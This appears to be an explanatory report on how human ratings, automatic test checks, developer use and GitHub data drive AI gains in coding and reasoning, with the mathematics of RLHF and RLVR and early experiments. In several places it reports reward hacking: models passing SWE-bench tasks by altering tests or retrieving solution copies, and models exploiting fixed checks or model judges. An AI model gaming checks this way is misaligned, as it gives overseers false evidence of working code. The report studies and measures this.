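# Human feedback, developer use and GitHub data as sources of AI progress in coding and reasoning

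## How models learn to code and reason, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a vast collection of writing and computer code, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Since the early 2020s, these models' scores on programming and mathematics tests have risen steeply. Practical use followed rather suddenly. In February 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents (models that can open files, edit them and run programs) "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for the evaluation group METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities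 that matter for AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure.

The cause of the rise is less settled. One explanation is that it came from paid raters who compare the models' answers, developers who accept or reject suggestions as they work, and programmers whose code on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, went into the training data. On this view, the models have absorbed a great deal of human correction but gained no new ability to reason.

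The term "human feedback" covers several signals that work differently, which makes its role in AI progress harder to judge. Much of the recent training for code and mathematics uses no human ratings. Instead, a program runs the model's code against tests or compares its answer with a known one, and the result serves as the feedback.

### One bug, followed through the stages

Open-source software for online shops might have a small bug in the function that calculates how many pages of search results to show. The function divides the number of results by ten and drops the remainder, so a search with 101 results gets 10 pages and nobody sees the last result. A customer reports this. A maintainer changes the function to round up, adds a test, and submits both as a pull request, a proposed change that other people can discuss and test before it joins the main code.

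In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next fragment of text and code, and training adjusts the billions of numbers (parameters) that determine its behaviour after each error. The data may include the customer's report, the old line of code and the new one, along with thousands of other places where programmers rounded a division up. People contribute to this stage as writers, and hardly any of them wrote with a model in mind. The resulting base model may well have the knowledge needed to fix the bug, but it has no particular tendency to use it. Given the customer's report, it might continue with a second customer making the same complaint, because that often follows a bug report on a web page.

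Developers then fine-tune the base model on requests paired with good responses, which people write or select. One example might pair a bug report with a corrected line of code and a short explanation. The model is still trained to predict text, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set, and afterwards it tends to answer a bug report with a fix.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge what the model produces. Suppose it offers two fixes for the shop. One rounds up correctly, while the other still drops the remainder but always adds a page, which works for 101 items but gives an empty eleventh page for 100. A rater picks the fix that seems better, and a hurried rater may well pick the faulty one if its explanation reads better. Developers train a reward model to predict many such choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward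 model scores highly. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) surveyed work up to April 2025 in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* and concluded that RLHF does well at making models helpful and harmless but is poorly suited to reasoning, where many steps have to stay consistent.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check. Karpathy called it the "de facto new major stage" of training in a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025). Alibaba's Qwen Team described how a pull request becomes a training task in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). In the shop example, a pipeline would split the merged change into the fix and the test, restore the code to its state before the fix, and package it so that it can run on its own. It would then check that the test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. The model gets the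 bug report and the broken code and makes many attempts, each of which passes or fails. Training makes whatever led to a pass more likely. The general method is to generate several candidates, evaluate them with an outside signal, and raise the probability of the successful ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to earlier work on prompting and answer-checking.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), no one rates the model's attempts, but people still supply the tasks. For a task based on a bug fix, a customer wrote the bug report and a maintainer wrote the fix and the test. Other tasks come from paid work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described "an entire supply chain of companies" that build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or Excel.

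The check's reliability also depends on the test. If the maintainer's test tries only 101 items, the fix that always adds a page passes, and training rewards it. The Qwen Team found other problems in real GitHub tasks, including instructions that relied on private Slack discussions and tests that passed only if the solution reproduced a typing error from the original code. A correct solution can fail a test like that, and the model then learns from the wrong result.

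Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer could collect a strong model's successful repairs of the shop bug, including its reasoning, and fine-tune a smaller model on them, as DeepSeek's developers did with outputs of their reasoning model R1. This step needs no new human writing or ratings, although the smaller model still benefits indirectly from the human work behind the stronger one. The order of all these stages can vary. Yue, Chen and colleagues describe the usual sequence as pretraining, fine-tuning, then RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and distillation can happen at any point where fine-tuning does.

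The scaffold is the software around the finished model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and further attempts. It involves no training. In the shop, the scaffold lets the model search the code for the page-count function, edit it, run the tests and read the error message. If the model first tried the always-add-a-page fix, a failed test at 100 items could lead it to correct the mistake. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into three parts that can each improve: its assets (memory, skills and tools), its architecture, and the model's parameters.

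People contribute again at the end, when engineers write the scaffold and users keep, edit or reject the fix. Some companies train the model on users' reactions. *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)*, by the makers of the coding tool Kiro, instead describes how they study records of real sessions and rewrite the instructions and tool descriptions. User behaviour can therefore help improve a product without the model being retrained.

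### The kinds of feedback

Some signals combine these types, such as a hybrid check that runs the tests first and then uses a second model to grade the code's style or safety. The main types differ in who or what judges the output, and so in which mistakes they miss.

| Signal | Source of the verdict | What could slip through in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | A person comparing answers, then a reward model that predicts such choices | The empty eleventh page, if the rater never runs the code |
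| AI ratings | Another model ranking the answers | The same mistake, with a bias towards answers like the judge's own |
| Automatic checks | Unit tests or a known answer | Any case that the tests leave out |
| User-interaction feedback | A developer keeping, editing or rejecting the code | Faults that appear only after release |

According to the Qwen Team, tests are cheap to run and fairly hard to fool but check only a small part of what the user wanted; model judges assess more of it, but a model in training learns to exploit them; and human experts are reliable but too expensive to use at scale. The team considers users the most faithful judges, and training on their feedback raised its model's score on one private coding benchmark by 13.3 percentage points. Developer feedback can therefore raise scores, but a benchmark total can't show whether it gave the model any ability it lacked before.

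### Three things a higher score can mean

Suppose a new model fixes the shop bug at the first attempt, where its predecessor did not.

The new model's score may be misleading. The model may have been trained on the maintainer's fix (contamination), or it may have passed by altering the test (reward hacking). Testing it on bugs written after the training data was collected would reveal contamination, and closer monitoring would reveal hacking. In the Qwen Team's training runs, attempts in which the model retrieved a copy of the solution passed 72% of the time, against 60% overall. The team then filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored the model's behaviour. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a test built from real GitHub issues, passes obtained by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% of tasks, while clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If those two categories cover every pass, the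 total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61% even though the model solved about 50% more tasks without hacking.

The new model may instead be using an old ability more dependably, which researchers call elicitation. They can test for this by giving the old model more attempts. If it fixes the bug once in twenty tries, a hundred tries will almost certainly include a success, and training has turned an occasional success into a routine one. Researchers write the chance of success in a single attempt as pass@1 and the chance of at least one success in k attempts as pass@k. A gap between the two models that is wide at pass@1 and closes as k grows indicates elicitation.

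Elicitation can be very valuable, for a reason that Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University gave in his published keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). An agent with 70% accuracy might solve the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a company can hand those tasks over to it, or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of its attempts at any task. Both agents would score 70% on the benchmarks that his team examined.

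The remaining possibility is that training produces a new ability. Evidence for this would be the trained model solving a problem that nobody had solved, or one that the starting model can't solve within any practical number of attempts. The limit has to be practical because random typing would eventually produce the shop's fix. The structure of solutions can also be informative. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined solutions to a number puzzle and found that trained models succeeded with structures absent from their training, which pass@k alone would not reveal.

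A score can rise for all these reasons at once, and it can also rise for reasons unrelated to training if the new model has a better scaffold or more computing time. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask for comparisons between the updated agent and a frozen copy, with equal resources, on tasks that neither has practiced on. Pan and colleagues warn that even among trained models, a gain may come from quirks of the training pipeline, such as how developers chose the data or sampled the answers.

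### Who holds which view

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University is probably the sceptic whose view comes closest to the explanation in question. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) discusses the sources of these models' power and the misconceptions about them. He was blunter in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), saying, "There is no extra magic." His working hypothesis is that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but nearer to pattern matching. The chain of thought that the model writes before its answer helps it retrieve related material, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. On this view, models improve fastest at code and mathematics because answers there are plainly right or wrong,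 which gives training a clear signal.

The best-known evidence from Kambhampati's laboratory is a 2025 experiment in which researchers replaced correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. This is evidence against reading the chain of thought as a record of the model's reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about whether training widened the range of problems a model can solve, and Kambhampati doesn't deny the models' results. He replied "We are in wondrous times" when asked about an OpenAI model's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

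Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees that the models work by retrieval. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he told the magazine. He dismissed Apple's results, in which reasoning models broke down on surprisingly simple problems, as the product of a training quirk in now-obsolete models. As evidence, he pointed to the published chain of thought behind the unit distance proof. But OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Outsiders can check the proof, but they can't use the summary to establish how the model found it.

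Karpathy wrote that models trained on automatic checks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. The Qwen Team expects this kind of training to produce lasting growth in ability if the checks keep improving. Once a model learns to game a fixed check, it stops learning anything useful from the reward.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, credits software outside the model. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* he wrote of Anthropic's coding agent: "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He means that it combines a neural network with hand-written rules, and he cited a component of 3,167 lines, with 486 branch points, in the product's leaked source code. The component exists, but its size doesn't show how much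 it contributes. Measuring that would require testing the same model with and without it, and Marcus offers no such comparison. Zhou and colleagues note that a simple fixed sequence of locating, repairing and validating can compete with elaborate agents.

Marcus has been more guarded about mathematics. When OpenAI released a large batch of new results in October 2026, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence or "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data", and that the company had disclosed too little to tell. Lean is a language in which a computer can check proofs. The following month, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". He gave much of the credit to Alpöge's months of guidance, Lean and its human-built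 library of formal mathematics, and doubted the method would work in fields without such checks.

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor are often grouped with the sceptics, but Narayanan said in the keynote, "We're not AI skeptics." They accept that capability has risen sharply but dispute what people infer from it. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that a team can answer for. Agents have shortened the second part. In the shop, an agent can correct the page count in moments, but someone still has to decide whether customers want pages at all and take responsibility for the release. Narayanan's team also measured reliability, including consistency across repeated runs, in models released over roughly two years. Reliability rose by only five or ten percentage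 points, while accuracy rose steeply.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argued that models can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have to do so "within real organizations doing real tasks", which limits the pace of progress. On this view, learning from users is mostly a limit on future progress, whereas the popular explanation treats it as the cause of past gains. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan expected AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people the work between those tasks.

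Among researchers who run training experiments, the argument has narrowed to RLVR. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) sets out the two sides. Yue and colleagues found that RLVR often helps when a model gets few attempts, but that with many attempts the base model catches up and may overtake, which would suggest that training only made existing abilities more reliable. Yuan and colleagues found that models can learn through RLVR to combine skills they picked up in pretraining. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. For example, a base model might know how to round a division up and how to trace a wrong number back to its source, but never do both in a thousand attempts at the shop bug. After training, it might do both almost every time. It would have gained neither skill from training, but it could now make a repair that had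 been out of its practical reach.

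## What feedback can and cannot change in a model, in theory

The dispute over RLVR is about how far training can move a model from its starting point, and part of the answer follows from the mathematics. RLHF and RLVR both usually train a model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from that starting point. They differ in where the reward comes from.

### From comparisons to a reward

Raters in RLHF pick the better of two answers, so developers need a way to turn choices into scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

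exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

A rater is predicted to be equally likely to choose either of two answers with equal scores. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The predicted choices depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a question changes none of them. A reward model can therefore rank two fixes for the shop's page count without indicating whether either is fit to release.

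The next step is to train the language model against those scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model).

The KL divergence measures drift as the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers that the new model gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. Developers penalize drift because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and because a model trained only to maximize reward may end up giving one high-scoring answer every time.

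This objective has an exact solution:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. With some rearranging, the objective becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and this solution. Z doesn't depend on the new model, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two models are identical. The best new model is therefore the solution itself. Rafailov and colleagues also turned the formula round to express the reward through the two models' probabilities. Z then cancels whenever one compares two answers to the same question, which lets developers train directly on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

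### A worked example

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0, as in RLVR. If β is about 0.145, then exp(1/β) is about 1000, and training to the ideal solution multiplies the odds of success by 1000. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has odds of 1 to 99, which become 1000 to 99, a success rate of about 91%. A model that succeeds once in a billion tries improves to only about once in a million.

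The penalty on drift explains the difference. Making a correct answer certain incurs a penalty of β times the logarithm of one over its old probability. If the old probability was 1%, the penalty is 0.67 points and the reward gained is almost a full point, so the ideal solution moves the answer most of the way to certainty. If it was one in a billion, the penalty is 3 points for the same reward, so the ideal solution leaves the answer rare.

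| Starting chance per try | Starting model, 256 tries | After training, one try | After training, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 91% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 9% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 4 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 4,000 |

In the top row, the trained model does in one try what the starting model needed 256 tries to do, which is the plainest form of elicitation. The middle row is harder to classify because the starting model would probably fail even with 256 tries, while the trained model would succeed with the same number.

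### Measuring success over many tries

The simplest way to estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is to make k attempts at each problem and record whether any worked, but the result is very noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew a larger number of answers n for each problem, counted the correct ones c, and computed

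1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

then averaged over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of picks that contain no correct answer. With ten answers, two of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible picks and 56 contain only failures, which gives 78%. It is tempting to take the observed success rate of 20% and compute 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, but that gives 67%, and on average this shortcut comes out too low. The estimator above is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true value.

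Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on GitHub code, on their set of 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt at each problem and 70.2% with a hundred. For one of their models, the best sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, rose from 0.2 for one attempt to 0.8 for a hundred. A comparison at a single temperature can therefore favour either few attempts or many.

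*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it has some chance of solving under unlimited sampling. Taken literally, this includes every problem with a written solution. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability above zero, so every finite text has some chance of appearing, including a correct proof of anything provable. In practice, researchers limit the number of attempts. Zhai and colleagues allowed 64, and Yue and colleagues often allowed 128 or 1,024.

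Many experiments use a sampling setting called top-p at 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens at each step. Some answers then cannot be drawn however many samples are taken, even though the model gives them a small probability. The boundary therefore depends on the model, the number of samples and the sampling rules.

A model that fails every try within the budget may also still have a small chance of solving the problem. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, one can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. For a problem at that limit, the ideal update in the worked example would raise the success rate to about 27%. Training could therefore take a model from no recorded successes in thousands of tries to solving the problem about a quarter of the time, and the update would need only the starting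 model's own rare successes.

### The argument that feedback only reweights

Yue and colleagues make the strongest case that the base model sets an upper bound on what RLVR can reach. They find that the base model already produces the lines of reasoning that the trained model uses. The closed-form solution seems to support them, because it only multiplies the probabilities from before training, so an answer that started with zero probability would stay at zero.

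Wu and colleagues worked out that when rewards are only 0 or 1, the formula raises the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor. The mix of correct methods therefore stays the same, and the expected pass@k can't fall at any k. So if a base model overtakes its trained version when both get many attempts, as Yue and colleagues reported, the training must have done something other than ideal reweighting.

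*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) followed 1,530 valid solutions to arithmetic problems through RLVR training and measured how likely the model was to write each part. The likelihood per token fell by a factor of about 90 in the opening, before the first operation, but only by a factor of about 1.3 over the remaining steps. This suggests that the model could still carry out the alternative methods but had almost stopped starting them.

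The argument has a deeper weakness: any change to a language model counts as "reweighting". Even a network with random parameters gives every text a probability above zero, so pretraining is also a reweighting, but that doesn't mean the random network already knew how to program. The argument therefore has to be about how far feedback can shift these probabilities with a realistic amount of sampling.

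### Rounds, rare successes and long tasks

Training happens in many rounds, and their effects can compound. If developers make the newly trained model the reference point for the next round's penalty, each round in the worked example multiplies the odds by 1000 again, so three rounds raise a one-in-a-billion chance to an even one. Some recipes reset the reference this way, including Nvidia's ProRL, the main one that Wu and colleagues studied.

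Even with a fixed reference, the usual algorithm can move a model much further than the worked example suggests. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. This gives rare successes a large weight. When 1% of answers succeed, each success counts for about +10 and each failure for about −0.1. Mroueh proved that under ideal rounds the success rate settles above where it began, if it began above zero. With the β of the worked example and the small stabilising constant from Mroueh's plots, Mroueh's equation for the success rate gives a rise from one in a billion to almost 100% in a single round.

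No real run would do that, because the equation averages over every answer the model could give, while a training run learns only from the answers it samples. With groups of eight and a success rate of one in a billion, the first success would appear after about 125 million groups on average. In a group with no success, every answer earns a reward of zero, so none differs from the group's average and the task's reward gives the model nothing to learn from. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) note in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* that one popular algorithm, DAPO, drops groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong.

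A model also learns poorly from a single success. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that the part of the update that comes from successes then depends on one sample, so its accidental features aren't averaged out. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a more general limit in a simplified model and calls it the "base model barrier". The number of reward checks needed to push errors below a level set by the base model can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Running several checks per round helps but doesn't remove the barrier.

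The practical limit is therefore what the model can sample. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the term "effective rewardable support" for the successful attempts that are still likely enough to turn up within a given sampling budget. Training can shrink this set as well as enlarge it. In that study's experiments, training a model to follow instructions made successful mathematics answers harder to find, which then held back later training on mathematics.

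Training on short tasks can help a model get past this limit on long ones. Suppose every step of a ten-step task must go right. A model that gets each step right half the time finishes the task 0.1% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 60% of the time. With thirty steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about one in a billion to 21%. Training the weaker model directly on the thirty-step task would fail because there would be practically no successes to reward. But developers can train it on shorter tasks that use the same steps, and if the greater reliability carries over, the model will solve long tasks that it would in practice never have finished before. Rewarding individual steps would also help, since Pan and colleagues point out that a reward given only at the end is the sparsest kind, but this requires a trustworthy judge of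 each step.

Even a change that large is probably only elicitation for the ten-step task, since the starting model has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 tries. For the thirty-step task, no realistic number of complete attempts would be enough, so by the practical test the model has gained a new ability, although the learning was the same in both cases.

A fair defense of the reweighting view is that if something can check each step, the starting model could retry every step until it passes, and would need only about sixty attempts to finish all thirty steps. In programming, tests can often check parts of the work, so software around the starting model might provide much of the same benefit as training. This doesn't work where only the final result can be checked. The arithmetic also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, but real mistakes tend to cluster around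 what the model doesn't understand.

Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the few task types where ProRL kept its lead over the base model. Rewarding complete solutions may have helped the model combine partly reliable skills more consistently. They also suggest that training may simply have taught the model to write its answers in the format the checker accepts.

Zhai and colleagues report that reinforcement learning widened the boundary on tool-use tasks in which each step depends on the result of the last. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must look up the director before it knows what to search for next, so repeating a single search many times doesn't help, short of a lucky guess. They attribute the gain to a reweighting of the base model's existing strategies, so reweighting is evidently compatible with a wider practical boundary.

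The formula also treats each question separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Practice on one bug can therefore make an untried fix for another bug more likely. Liu and colleagues split any change in one-try accuracy into three parts: corrected failures for which a search of the old model's answers had found a solution, corrected failures for which it had not, and, subtracted from these, old successes that were lost. When they fine-tuned models on solutions found by search, the models also solved some new problems that search had missed. The search drew only eight answers per problem, so this is weak evidence of new ability, but it does show that learning spread beyond the training questions.

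### Why an imperfect reward stops tracking quality

Real rewards only approximate what people want, unlike the correct reward assumed so far. The shop's weak test, for example, passes both the correct fix and the one that always adds a page. Suppose the starting model writes the correct fix 1% of the time and the other fix 5% of the time. Training multiplies both rates by the same factor, so when the pass rate rises from 6% to 98%, the rate of correct fixes rises only from 1% to 16%. Further training can't raise the rate of correct fixes above 17%, because both fixes receive the same reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) accordingly limits its guarantee of steady improvement to rewards without errors.

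Optimising a language model against a learned reward model can make its true quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in a classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and optimised a language model against these proxies. As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

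They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that simple curves fitted the gold reward. When the language model generated n answers and the proxy picked the best, the curve was d(a − b·d), which peaks at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, it was d(a − b·log d). The constants a and b depended on the proxy's size and training data. They chose the first curve using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the fall in gold reward, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early and gave no better gold reward at the same d. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

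Part of the gap comes from selection. If the proxy's score is true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring answers tend to have errors that raised their scores. When quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, half of any apparent gain is real. But under those assumptions true quality still rises with the score, so this effect can't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

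*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), named after the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, describes how the effect of optimising against a reward model depends on how common its very large errors are relative to very good answers. If the errors are rarer, more optimisation keeps helping. As they become relatively more common, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, because the top scores go mostly to answers whose scores are far too high. Drift makes such errors more likely, since the answers become less and less like those the reward model was trained on.

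*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods such as that of Rafailov and colleagues, which have no separate reward model, and fitted it with the curve used for reinforcement learning. A bad enough proxy may bring no early benefit. In an experiment on legal reasoning, *Better Call Reward* (2026) rewarded surface features of the text, and the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

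Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much the amount of human feedback matters, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In their model, the true gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the drift allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing more drift than the data supports risks over-optimisation, and allowing less wastes some of the data. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

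Returns diminish steeply because of the logarithm. When data is the limiting factor, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the gain by only about 22%. If that holds for human raters, collecting more ratings of the same kind is an unlikely cause of a steep rise in coding scores. However, the theorem assumes that developers choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality. It doesn't cover developers who keep collecting ratings on an improving model's best answers, and they could do better.

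## Experiments on training with human ratings

To find out whether training on human ratings makes a model more correct or only more pleasing, researchers need a measure of success that doesn't depend on the raters' judgment. The early experiments had one, and they still provide some of the clearest comparisons, although their models are obsolete.

### Early experiments, 2017 to 2023

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games, years before anyone used it on a coding assistant. Contractors read a short description of a task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and trained the program to earn high scores from it. As training continued, the contractors compared clips of the program's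 latest behaviour. The tasks had built-in scores, which the researchers hid from the program and used only to evaluate it.

On eight robotics tasks, the program did nearly as well with 700 human comparisons per task as programs trained directly on the hidden score. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. The program never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

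Human ratings worked better than the score in the racing game Enduro. A program that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, but the contractors gave credit for any progress towards passing one. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no score existed. The robot learned the skill by practising in the simulator, and the ratings guided what it practised. Human ratings can therefore help produce a behaviour that the starting program lacked. A model trained with RLVR learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but a person can still pick the attempt that came closest.

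The researchers had to keep collecting ratings throughout training. When they collected every comparison at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Gao and colleagues later measured the same kind of failure in language models.

OpenAI then used the method on GPT-3, its largest language model at the time. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank model outputs. They used about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning on the contractors' answers, 33,000 for training the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. They also preferred a version of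 InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The researchers also ran all the models on public tests. The table gives their scores when the prompt contained no examples. The first four columns of scores are for models with 175 billion parameters, and the last is for the small model that raters preferred to GPT-3.

| Test | GPT-3 | After demonstrations | After ratings | Ratings, with pretraining text mixed in | Small preferred model |
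|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 45.5 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 25.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 55.2 |
| Judging whether a claim follows (RTE) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 | 53.8 |

The small model did worse than GPT-3 on all five tests, and much worse on four of them, so the raters' preference can't have reflected the abilities these tests measure. It largely reflected whether the model did what the customer had asked. In one published example, the prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

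In the table, most of the decline on DROP came from training on demonstrations, while reading comprehension and translation scores fell mainly at the rating stage. Mixing pretraining text back into the training reversed much of the decline. Some of the ability that appeared lost also seems to have remained. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the model trained on demonstrations scored 35.9 on DROP, compared with 35.3 for GPT-3. The model trained on ratings without the added pretraining text still scored only 27.8.

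InstructGPT became more accurate in some ways that raters could notice. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also answered questions about code more reliably, although its fine-tuning data contained little code. GPT-3 already gave an answer about half the time to the one such question that Ouyang and colleagues printed. This suggests that fine-tuning elicited an ability GPT-3 already had.

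The most direct evidence on exam ability comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared one model before and after RLHF. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam results came mainly from pretraining. RLHF made GPT-4 much better at rejecting popular misconceptions, but it also made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. Before RLHF, answers that the model gave an 80% chance of being right were right about 80% of the time. Afterwards, the probabilities it gave matched its accuracy considerably less well.

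Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test because the model doesn't have to carry out a long piece of work, and an average score can hide gains and losses that cancel out. The same report also includes programming results. The base model solved 67% of the 164 problems on which Codex had managed 28.8% two years earlier, an improvement that needed no human ratings. The RLHF version solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from the practice site Leetcode and ranked in the bottom 5% on the competition site Codeforces. A model could therefore go through extensive RLHF and please its users but still be poor at difficult programming.

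### Human labels on each step of reasoning

People can also judge whether an answer is right and where it goes wrong, rather than which answer they prefer. A reviewer of the faulty shop fix could approve the line that divides by ten and flag the line that always adds a page. Researchers call this step-by-step feedback "process supervision" and feedback on the final answer alone "outcome supervision."

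In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on individual steps with feedback on final answers, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school math problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 labels on individual steps. The researchers counted two kinds of error, wrong final answers and correct answers reached through a faulty step.

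Rewarding a model for correct final answers cut its share of wrong answers from 41.5% to 23.5%. A model trained to imitate complete human-written solutions did only slightly better, at 22.3%. Reasoning quality differed more. A model that learned from final answers, with almost no human-written reasoning, made a faulty step in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the correct answer, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on human solutions and step labels. These figures are rough, since the 12.4% is an average over raters and would be 2.1% counting only errors that both raters saw, or 22.8% counting errors that either rater saw.

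The human labels were also partly replaceable. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model on final answers alone and found that its scores agreed better with the annotators' step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Training against this reward model reduced the 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that the effect may be specific to their dataset.

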